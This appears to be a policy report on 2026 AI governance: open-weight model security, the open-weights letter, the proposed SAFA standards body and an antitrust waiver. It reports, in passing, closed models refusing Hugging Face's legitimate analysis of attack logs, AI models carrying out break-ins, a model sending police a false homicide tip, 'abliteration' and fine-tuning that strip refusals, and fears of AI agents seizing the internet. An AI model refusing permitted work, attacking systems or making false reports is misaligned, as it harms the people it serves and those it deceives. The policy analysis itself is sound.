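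Others have since moved RAND's security levels closer to being a standard. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, asks developers of the riskiest models to report how well their security matches relevant guidance, and gives RAND's report as an example. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, who are turning the top level into a technical standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

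RAND left open-weight models off its security scale rather than ranking them at the bottom, reasoning that there is no value in securing particular copies of a public model. Under the EU code, likewise, a developer's duty to guard the weights ends when it publishes them. An open-weight developer can therefore comply by protecting the weights until release. But a regulator could easily adopt RAND's levels without this exception. A rule requiring SL3 protection for the weights of any model sold above a certain ability would look like ordinary good practice, and it would ban open-weight models of that ability.

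*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques that developers use to build models. Published weights reveal only some of those techniques, so a developer could publish its weights and still protect the rest at a high security level.

### Monitoring, withdrawal and safeguards that last

A closed developer usually runs its model on computers it owns or rents, so every request passes through its systems. An open-weight developer can monitor only the customers who use the version it hosts. A rule could require the cloud companies that host open-weight models to do the monitoring instead. That would catch some misuse, but it would miss criminals with enough hardware to run the model themselves.

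A developer that can monitor a model may still miss problems, as the three break-ins by Anthropic's models showed. A rule that tests for monitoring should therefore be based on what the developer actually detects, which is harder to certify than whether it keeps logs.

An open-weight developer cannot fully withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. By contrast, Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within hours in June. The EU code calls for developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if it turns out to be unacceptably risky. An open-weight developer could take down the download page and change the licence, and law-abiding companies might well stop using the model, but people who wanted it for an attack would keep their copies.

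Some closed models, such as those Cohere installs on its customers' computers, would also fail a strict version of this requirement. The developer of a closed model can't recall stolen weights either, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

The last requirement is that safeguards hold up when users try to get around them. The EU code says they should be robust to jailbreaks and to "fine-tuning attacks", in which someone trains the model a little further until it stops refusing. This is routine with open weights. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that many "abliterated" models, which are copies with the refusals removed, are available on Hugging Face. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told the site that abliteration lets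 people use abilities the developer tried to block, but doesn't make a model more capable.

Anthropic's cyber tests of Claude Opus 5.5 suggest how much protection could be lost by making a model's weights public. The filters kept the model from completing any task for ordinary users, but it succeeded in most attempts under Red Team Access. If Anthropic published the weights, anyone could run the model without the filters and would probably do at least as well as the Red Team users.

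An open-weight developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for a user to unlock. This looks more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model that is good at writing software will also tend to be good at finding flaws in it. A determined user could also train the missing knowledge back in. Open-weight developers can meet this requirement in part, but how fully they can meet it has to be tested by experiment.

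### The July letter and Anthropic's answer

In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A week later, on 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a letter defending open weights, as Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) reported. The Trump administration was then reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The letter asks Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models, but it doesn't mention China.

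The open-weights letter launched with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Within three days the letter had 77 signatories. Google and OpenAI were among them, according to Hemmadi's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley’s defence of open AI models* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the letter's full text, lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, but Anthropic is not one of them.

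The letter argues that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. It concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can take back released weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that many outside researchers will find and fix more problems than one company can. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates a few points where failure would be disastrous.

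The attack on Hugging Face that month gave the letter's supporters an unusually good example. A closed developer's models carried out the attack. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. The case shows that a closed developer's safeguards can obstruct the victim of an attack, which a security rule ought to count as a drawback, but one case can't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

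Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He acknowledged that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his aim.

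Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claims about safety. He thinks it at least as likely that broad access to capable models will help attackers more than defenders, and his main example is biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while a defence against it would take years to make and distribute. He asked for three policies instead of a ban:

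- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, or copying a model through its answers;
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

He thinks tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous. This position is much more modest than the one his critics attributed to him, and it would make it possible for open-weight developers to pass.

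Whether a model passes a security test depends largely on how the tester treats safeguards. If the tester examines each model as the developer ships it, a closed model can pass because of its filter. If the tester assumes that users will remove whatever safeguards they can, an open-weight model with identical abilities will fail. The second approach is realistic, since users do remove safeguards. But it means a single test for everyone could still keep most capable open-weight models off the market, and Amodei does not say in his post what should happen to a model that fails.

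### Who profits from each answer

Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, so it gains from every additional model people use. The letter also asks the government to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, which would increase demand for Nvidia's chips. Other signatories, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, rent out computing power for running open models. Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst invest in AI startups. Many of the rest buy AI and want it to be cheap. Replit sells a tool for building software with AI, and its head of AI said in Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. Cohere releases open-weight models to win users for its paid products. Its co-founder Nick Frosst spoke of resisting "tech oligarchy control" in a post quoted by BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley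 heavyweights in call for open-source AI*.

OpenAI and Google fit the pattern less well, because they mostly sell closed models. They gave up little by signing, though, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything. Eight of Project Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners also signed, including Microsoft, Amazon and CrowdStrike. These eight accepted privileged access to a closed model in April, then warned in July against letting a few providers control critical technology. The two positions are compatible, but the letter was not a statement by outsiders.

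On the other side, Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit greatly from a threshold that open-weight models could not meet. Axios pointed out that open models could turn AI into something like a commodity and reduce both companies' margins just as they prepared to sell shares. The threat is already visible on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese models grew from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to more than 50% by June 2026, according to Forkast's *25 tech giants defend open-weight AI*. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily and probably care more about price than a typical large company does, so the figure likely overstates the change in the whole market.

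Two of Amodei's three proposals, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors while placing almost no burden on Anthropic. The third, mandatory testing, would burden Anthropic as well. Chip controls would also reduce Nvidia's sales, so Huang has his own reasons to prefer a different policy.

Max von Thun, European director at the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly power, warned in November 2026 against letting closed AI developers form a "safety cartel". If they decide what counts as an acceptable risk, they also decide who may compete. He told Tom's Hardware that many of their views on safety are "very genuinely held", but these companies spend enormous sums, have little to stop customers from leaving, and need investors to believe that cheaper models won't overtake them. He would rather have public rules such as the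 EU's AI Act, and competition rules that stop AI companies from locking customers in.

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told the same site that the timing was suspicious, because American companies were calling for a slower pace just as cheap Chinese models undercut them. The timing is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks, because a capable model that anyone can download is a commercial threat to Anthropic and also what someone worried about misuse would fear. Either motive would have produced the same warnings in the same month. Loke thinks the companies have both.

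Von Thun's argument is a good reason not to let closed developers set the threshold. But we can't use it to decide where the threshold should be, because a company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it.

The closed developers also haven't won such a threshold in the United States. Forkast's *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* reports that the voluntary federal testing scheme officials presented to the industry in August excludes open-weight models. If that trade report is right, closed developers face delays of up to 30 days that their open-weight competitors don't, which is nearly the opposite of what von Thun fears.

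### How far open-weight models trail

In September Mozilla estimated that open-weight models trailed their leading closed American competitors in ability by just over four months, Tom's Hardware reported. Mozilla signed the July letter and may prefer a low estimate. But Amodei, whose interests favor a high one, wrote that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 had caught up deserves less weight because Moonshot sells the model.

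The four-month gap is an average across many abilities, and it may be longer or shorter in hacking or biology. If it holds for hacking, keeping a dangerous closed model from the public gives defenders about four months before attackers can download something similar. Anthropic had guessed that other companies would take six to twelve months to match Mythos Preview.

A small gap between open and closed models strengthens both sides' suspicions. Restrictions on open weights become more urgent, because dangerous abilities will soon exist in a form nobody can withdraw. The same restrictions also become more profitable for closed developers, who otherwise have only a short time to sell a better model.

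### Measuring the added risk

Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply contains a measurement of the disputed risk. The most useful measurement would be how much more harm people could do with a new model than with whatever they can already get.

Suppose testers strip the safeguards from a new open-weight model, train it further for hacking and give it 100 realistic attacks to carry out. It completes 32, and the best model already available to download completes 30 after the same treatment. Blocking the new model would do very little for security, and it would remove a competitor. If the new model completed 60 instead, the case for blocking or delaying it would be strong, unless defenders would gain even more from having it. The comparison should also include closed models that attackers can rent or jailbreak, because those may already pose some of the same danger.

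The EU code contains a crude version of this test. Its security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. This makes sense because there is little point in guarding a model that is worse than one anyone can already download. But with a gap of four months between closed and open models, a closed developer might be able to stop guarding a leading model within half a year of finishing it. The exemption also includes no method for comparing two models when one is better at biology and worse at everything else.

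Judging each release only by the risk it adds can miss a gradual increase. If each new model can complete two more attacks than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases attackers can complete 20 more than when testing began. A regulator would therefore also need a fixed limit, based on how much total harm is tolerable, that does not rise whenever someone publishes a better model.

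The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* argues that rules should depend on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone. That is mostly right, but requiring "enforceable controls" could bring back the withdrawal requirement, because an open-weight developer can enforce very few controls. Whoever writes the rule, including the standards body that the developers were planning, should have to show that a control reduces measured harm and that milder measures fall short before making it a condition of sale. The EU code already mentions one milder measure, giving vetted users access before releasing the weights.

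The same evidence should count against closed developers. If a model is too dangerous to publish, its theft would be dangerous too, so the rule should require protection that matches the attackers who would want it. RAND's SL2 does not consider theft by a developer's own staff. A rule that rejected an open-weight model because nobody could recall it, but let a closed developer keep an equally dangerous one at SL2, would be very hard to justify on security grounds.

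## The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a joint body that could write security rules for the most advanced AI. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a version that would have the US government's backing. By late September, the three companies were planning to start without that backing.

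### From the Frontier Model Forum to the G7

The companies already had a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its *Our purpose* describes the Forum as a way for companies to discuss and act on AI safety together, and promises an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds. Members use the Forum to compare methods and publish advice, but it cannot stop any of them from releasing a model.

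The companies asked for something stronger at the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026, five days after the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off two models. Hassabis told the heads of government that the world needed "a U.S.-led standards body" working closely with other democracies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged them to "resist the temptation to splinter", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned them not to cede their responsibilities to companies like his.

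Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the companies mainly wanted to avoid facing different rules in different countries. (Google and Meta both donate to Brookings, a Washington think tank.) That is a reasonable goal for a business, since passing one set of tests for every market saves time and money. But writing the rules also becomes more valuable when there are fewer sets of them.

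OpenAI was also supporting a more open route. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backed Appia, a project to turn international standards into practical checks that third parties can carry out. The paper also called for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing office.

### Hassabis's July proposal

Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the details on 14 July. At first, developers would submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deceptive behaviour. The tests would become compulsory once they had proved reliable.

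TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes Hassabis as saying the rules would cover frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, with others for industry, government and open-source developers. Constantin (2026) writes in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also slow the industry down if needed.

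Within a day the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had welcomed the idea, though Elon Musk of xAI called it only a good starting point for discussion. Amodei had argued in June for something stronger, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

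### How the government dropped out

The White House took the proposal seriously at first. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy cite a Bloomberg report of 17 July that officials were reviewing a version of it that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing. Officials even drafted an executive order to create a regulator run jointly by government and industry.

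The order then stalled. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by Li Jia for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who blame public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. These accounts could both be true, because Huang had become an informal adviser to President Trump. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

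If Zuckerberg did help to stop the order, he may have made things worse for Meta. Hassabis's version gave the government and open-source developers seats on the board, while three of Meta's competitors control the private version that followed.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already talking before Amodei called for them to coordinate in his essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described the body's provisional name and design.

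### Where the plan stood in December 2026

The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By 4 December, none of them had publicly confirmed that it had opened. On 14 October, Hassabis told a conference in Dublin that some form of international standards body would eventually be needed, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026), which suggests that the body he had proposed was not yet operating.

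OpenAI's confirmation is good evidence that the companies were working on a joint body. Most details of its design come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and Stan notes that her outlet did not verify their account. The founders may also have changed the design since September.

Other agreements went ahead in the meantime. In November six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration promising to develop and follow common technical standards. Google did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. On 4 December executives from all three SAFA founders attended the launch of a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace. Hassabis was the principles' most prominent supporter in the industry. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026)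 reports that the principles were not designed to shape future regulation. It also reports that Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and planned to spend more time on policy.

### What the founders would get to decide

#### Testing before release

The body Hassabis proposed would have tested models itself. SAFA would support testing by third parties, and its working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run its own tests. Some members wanted to add to the federal centre's existing tests because they doubted that the centre had the resources to keep up.

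They have a point. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, even less than the $15 million Axios reported and about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. The U.S. centre has had no permanent director since the summer and has stopped publishing its research.

No matter who runs the tests, the founders could decide which abilities to test for, how hard testers should try to get past a model's safeguards, and what counts as a failure. They would also decide what a developer must do after failing. If it only has to inform the other members, it can still launch on schedule, however strict the test was.

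#### Incident reporting

SAFA would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, so its founders would decide what counts as an incident. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent the police a false tip about a homicide. A rule limited to security breaches would not cover the false tip, because nobody broke into a computer or stole data, but most people would probably want to know about it.

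The founders would also set the reporting deadline. Anthropic discovered its three break-ins months after they happened. If the deadline runs from when a company notices an incident, a company that keeps poor records could report long after the incident and still comply. The founders would also decide whether reports go to the public, the government or only other members. Altman told a conference that the industry needs "a great culture of transparent reporting", but that doesn't commit OpenAI to anything specific.

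#### Qualifying auditors

SAFA would certify the organisations and people who audit AI developers. Auditors should be certified because anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor. The United Nations' technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, also asked for certified independent auditors, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

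Because the founders would choose who may examine them, they could keep out strict auditors without rejecting any by name. For example, they could require several years' experience with frontier models, which few people have unless they have worked for a large developer.

The founders may also hire their first auditors before SAFA has certified any. All three have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. SAFA would then face some pressure to approve auditors its founders were already paying.

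#### Interpreting earlier promises

Another job would be to set practical benchmarks for safety commitments that the three companies have already made in public, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This could be very useful because the companies promised in 2023 to test their models before release, and it is hard to hold them to that without knowing how much testing is enough. But the companies would be defining their own promise, and each would find it convenient to define it as what it already does.

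#### Deciding which models count

SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation. 李 reports that the working group did not expect Meta and many open-weight developers to be in the first round, but that SAFA's standards could later apply to their models if those became capable enough.

Suppose SAFA scores models out of 100, and the founders' best models score between 75 and 80, Meta's best scores 70, and the best open-weight model scores 66. A threshold of 72 would cover only the founders, and a threshold of 65 would cover everyone. The higher threshold would spare the founders' competitors the cost of the tests at first. But if Mozilla's estimate of a four-month gap is right, open-weight models could cross it within half a year, and their developers would then face rules they had no part in writing.

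Hassabis told Axios that the "frontier" label would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". If he is right, customers will prefer developers that have it, and those left out will be at a disadvantage. SAFA will then control something valuable even if no law requires anyone to join.

### Who would pay, lead and belong

Hassabis wrote in July that the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need expensive specialists and a lot of computing power, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The accounts of the September plan do not include a budget or a scale of fees. The number of members matters as much as the source of the money. If three founders split the cost equally, everyone on the staff would know that any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving.

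The working group discussed several people for chief executive and chair, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, and 李 adds that nobody had formally contacted some of the others. Choosing people from both parties would help SAFA survive a change of government.

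The candidates for scientific adviser have more direct conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, which tests AI models and would presumably want SAFA's certification. Paul Christiano advises the federal testing centre but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that part-owns OpenAI. Both know a great deal about the dangers of advanced AI, and it would be hard to find anyone with their experience and no ties to the field. SAFA could still require them to stay out of decisions that affect their own organisations.

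Meta is outside SAFA partly by choice, as Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Microsoft helped to found the Frontier Model Forum, but the reports do not list it among SAFA's founders. Smaller developers are more worried. Cohere's Aidan Gomez has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He says he does not oppose guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. Cohere signed the November declaration along with OpenAI and Anthropic, which supports his claim that he will accept common standards when he has a part in them.

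### How FINRA works

Stan reports that the companies based SAFA on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, a private nonprofit with authority from Congress. The Maloney Act, a 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, let brokers form associations to police themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that supervised brokers. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member of FINRA.

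FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms fund it through fees based on factors such as their revenue, staff and trading. The law requires FINRA to divide these fees fairly. Public members outnumber industry representatives on its board, and FINRA reserves some industry seats for small firms. Even so, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy mention concerns about "composition drift", in which public members acquire interests of their own and the board gradually loses sight of the public interest.

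FINRA can fine firms, suspend them or expel them, and it can bar individuals from the industry. These penalties work because a broker generally cannot do business with the public without belonging to FINRA. A firm or person that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

FINRA must also file all its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject many of them before they take effect. The law forbids rules that discriminate unfairly between brokers or burden competition more than the law's purposes require. If FINRA fails in its duties, the SEC can change its rules, remove its officers or withdraw its registration.

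American courts may require this supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can use on its own.

### What SAFA would lose without a public supervisor

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | None |
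| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary; details undecided |
| Funding | Fees from more than 3,000 firms | Not reported; Hassabis expected most of it to come from industry |
| Board | More public than industry members | Not reported; Hassabis proposed a majority of independent experts |
| Approval of rules | The SEC can reject them | No outside approval reported |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
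| Appeal to a public body | The SEC, then a federal court | None reported |

Suppose SAFA certifies only developers that can withdraw a model after release. No open-weight developer could meet that rule. If SAFA worked like FINRA, an open-weight developer could object during the comment period, and a public regulator would have to consider whether a less restrictive rule would be enough. If SAFA refused to certify the developer, it could appeal to the regulator and then to a court. Under the September plan, the developer could complain to SAFA, whose founders would gain from the rule, or bring an expensive competition lawsuit.

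A voluntary body also protects the public less, because the harshest penalty it can usually impose is expulsion. A broker that FINRA expels has to close. If SAFA expelled OpenAI for releasing a model that had failed SAFA's tests, OpenAI could go on selling the model the next day, though it would be embarrassed and might lose some large customers.

The founders could supply part of what is missing themselves. They could give the public a majority on the board, publish draft rules for comment and have independent arbitrators hear appeals. They could even agree by contract to fines for members that break the rules. But they cannot make Meta join, and they could presumably remove anything they put in SAFA's constitution, whereas FINRA has to go through the SEC to change its rules.

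In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The worry about White House control is easy to understand. In June, the government punished Anthropic without publishing its reasons. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff at the federal testing centre to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that officials could alter or bury the centre's findings.

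Congress designed the SEC to be more independent than that. It has up to five commissioners with fixed terms, and no more than three may come from one party. That protection weakened in 2025, when Trump ordered the SEC and similar agencies to send their major rules to the White House for review. Still, a supervisor's bad behavior is a reason to design a better supervisor, and it doesn't show that the founders can do without one.

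### The conditions that outsiders proposed

In July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy saw five unsolved problems, even though they could still assume that the Standards Authority would have a public supervisor.

The first was independence. They compare developers that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

The second was national security. A body that tests frontier models would soon produce findings that were themselves state secrets, which FINRA has never done. With early access to every leading model, it would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. A developer could protect its model to RAND's SL4 and still have it stolen from a testing body that had only reached SL2.

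They also doubted that foreign governments would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Events have supported them. On 22 September, two days before the report about SAFA, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The Straits Times describes their declaration as a call for binding government control to replace corporate self-regulation.

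The fourth problem was access and talent. Evaluators currently see only what each developer agrees to show them, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. The last problem was that nobody has a settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. A certificate can also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their models and filters after release.

The plan's first condition is that writing the specifications, building the testing tools, and evaluating the models should be separate jobs with separate funding. AI companies could pay for shared tools, perhaps through an existing engineering group such as MLCommons, but they should not fund the work of deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. For example, Google could buy the computers that run a test but could not pay the people who set the passing score.

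This would remove much of the founders' influence, but neutral funding may be hard to find. Congress gives the federal centre very little, and two of the largest private donors to AI safety, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have invested in Anthropic. But writing specifications costs far less than testing models, so a modest public grant might be enough.

Brookings says the companies' G7 offer should be accepted only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. It gives two examples from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and blacklists countries that ignore them. The Basel Committee, which was created in 1974 and not after the 2008 crisis as Brookings says, writes capital standards that national regulators impose on banks. Public officials run both bodies, so these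 examples give little support to a private standards body.

Brookings also wants the standards to cover how AI companies treat competitors and customers, including access to computing power. SAFA's reported functions include nothing like this, and its founders have no obvious reason to add it.

As reported, SAFA meets neither of Brookings' conditions. It also fails the first condition in the Council on Foreign Relations piece if the founders pay for it, because the same organisation would write the standards and might run the tests.

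More open ways of writing standards already existed. The day before the G7 meeting, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) published *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which invited industry, government, academics and civil society to write a risk management framework for frontier AI together. ANSI accredits the organisation doing the work. A process that needs broad agreement is usually slow, which is a drawback when new models appear every few months, but the founders could still submit SAFA's drafts to this one for comment.

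### Acting before governments do

The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, which counts against the idea that they planned SAFA to escape the government. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called on the US government to set formal standards and establish a regulator. The White House told the companies to go first, and Congress was doing little before the November elections. Hassabis thinks artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people at most mental work, is "probably only a few short years away". A private body could start sooner than a public one, pay salaries that attract specialists, and try tests that a law could later adopt.

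Altman adds that coordination would let companies "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". A developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to one that does not, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to slow down. A shared rule can solve this only if it covers everyone who might take those customers. With Meta, most open-weight developers and the Chinese companies outside SAFA, its members would still be under pressure to hurry.

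A voluntary body could make a law less likely. Legislators could point to SAFA when voters ask what anyone is doing about AI, and companies could argue that a public regulator would only duplicate its work. Brookings warned that narrow technical standards could give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said of SAFA that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards, and Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

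Not everyone in the industry is trying to avoid a law. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in October that AI needs regulation and that some of his colleagues should get over their "allergy" to it. But while Hassabis said in July that the founders' plan had a voluntary stage followed by a compulsory one, the reports from September worryingly describe only the voluntary stage.

The founders could deal with much of this worry by publishing a date, or a measure of how reliable the tests must be, after which they would ask Congress to take over from the voluntary scheme. ARI's blueprint for federal AI governance is one model for such a law. Under it, a public regulator would set the standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's own analysis and independent research. It could raise the standards but never lower them. The government could step in during an emergency, subject to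 prompt court review, and the law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A system like this could use SAFA's tests without giving the founders the final say.

In October Trump gave a new federal group 120 days to review AI's risks and the existing laws. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, who oversaw FINRA as chairman of the SEC. He has said existing laws can deal with the harms AI causes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the 120 days began with his appointment on 4 October, his group should finish around the start of February 2027. If SAFA has opened by then, Clayton could recommend putting it under a public supervisor, or he could cite it as a reason to leave the industry alone.

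## The request for an antitrust waiver and the case against it

Competing companies that agree on rules for their own industry risk breaking antitrust law, which exists to keep them competing. On 12 September 2026, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were privately discussing their standards body, Dario Amodei publicly asked the US government to relax that law for some kinds of cooperation on AI safety.

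### What Amodei asked for

His essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", argues that developers should slow the growth of AI's abilities until safety work catches up. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI*, he thought that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives two main reasons for his urgency. AI systems now help build their successors, which shortens the time between generations, and the attack on Hugging Face in July showed that existing safeguards were not good enough.

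Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he also hoped that developers in democratic countries would agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He wanted democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments too, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons.

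The evaluators raise few antitrust problems, because each company can give them access on its own. The limits are much harder to reconcile with antitrust law. According to Holland & Knight, companies might limit how much computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, or how far they let AI improve AI. They might also set checkpoints, such as requiring a developer whose model could break into software at a certain rate to pass further safety tests before continuing work on it.

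Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

A waiver covering companies' discussions would not necessarily protect the agreements they reached. Two companies might lawfully discuss how fast AI can safely advance, then break the law by agreeing on a speed. Amodei's plan requires such an agreement. The industry seems to have understood this problem. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

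Amodei himself thought that regulating all US frontier developers would work better than a voluntary agreement, because regulation would also reach companies that refused to cooperate; The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him to that effect. At the end of November he published a second essay with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei presents these principles as a minimum. A law of this kind would need no antitrust waiver, since each company would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with its competitors.

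### Why a company might not slow down alone

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to launch a new model now or spend three months improving its safeguards. The table shows one developer's profit in billions of dollars, after subtracting its expected accident costs.

| | Competitor delays | Competitor launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | 8 | 1 |
| Developer launches now | 11 | 6 |

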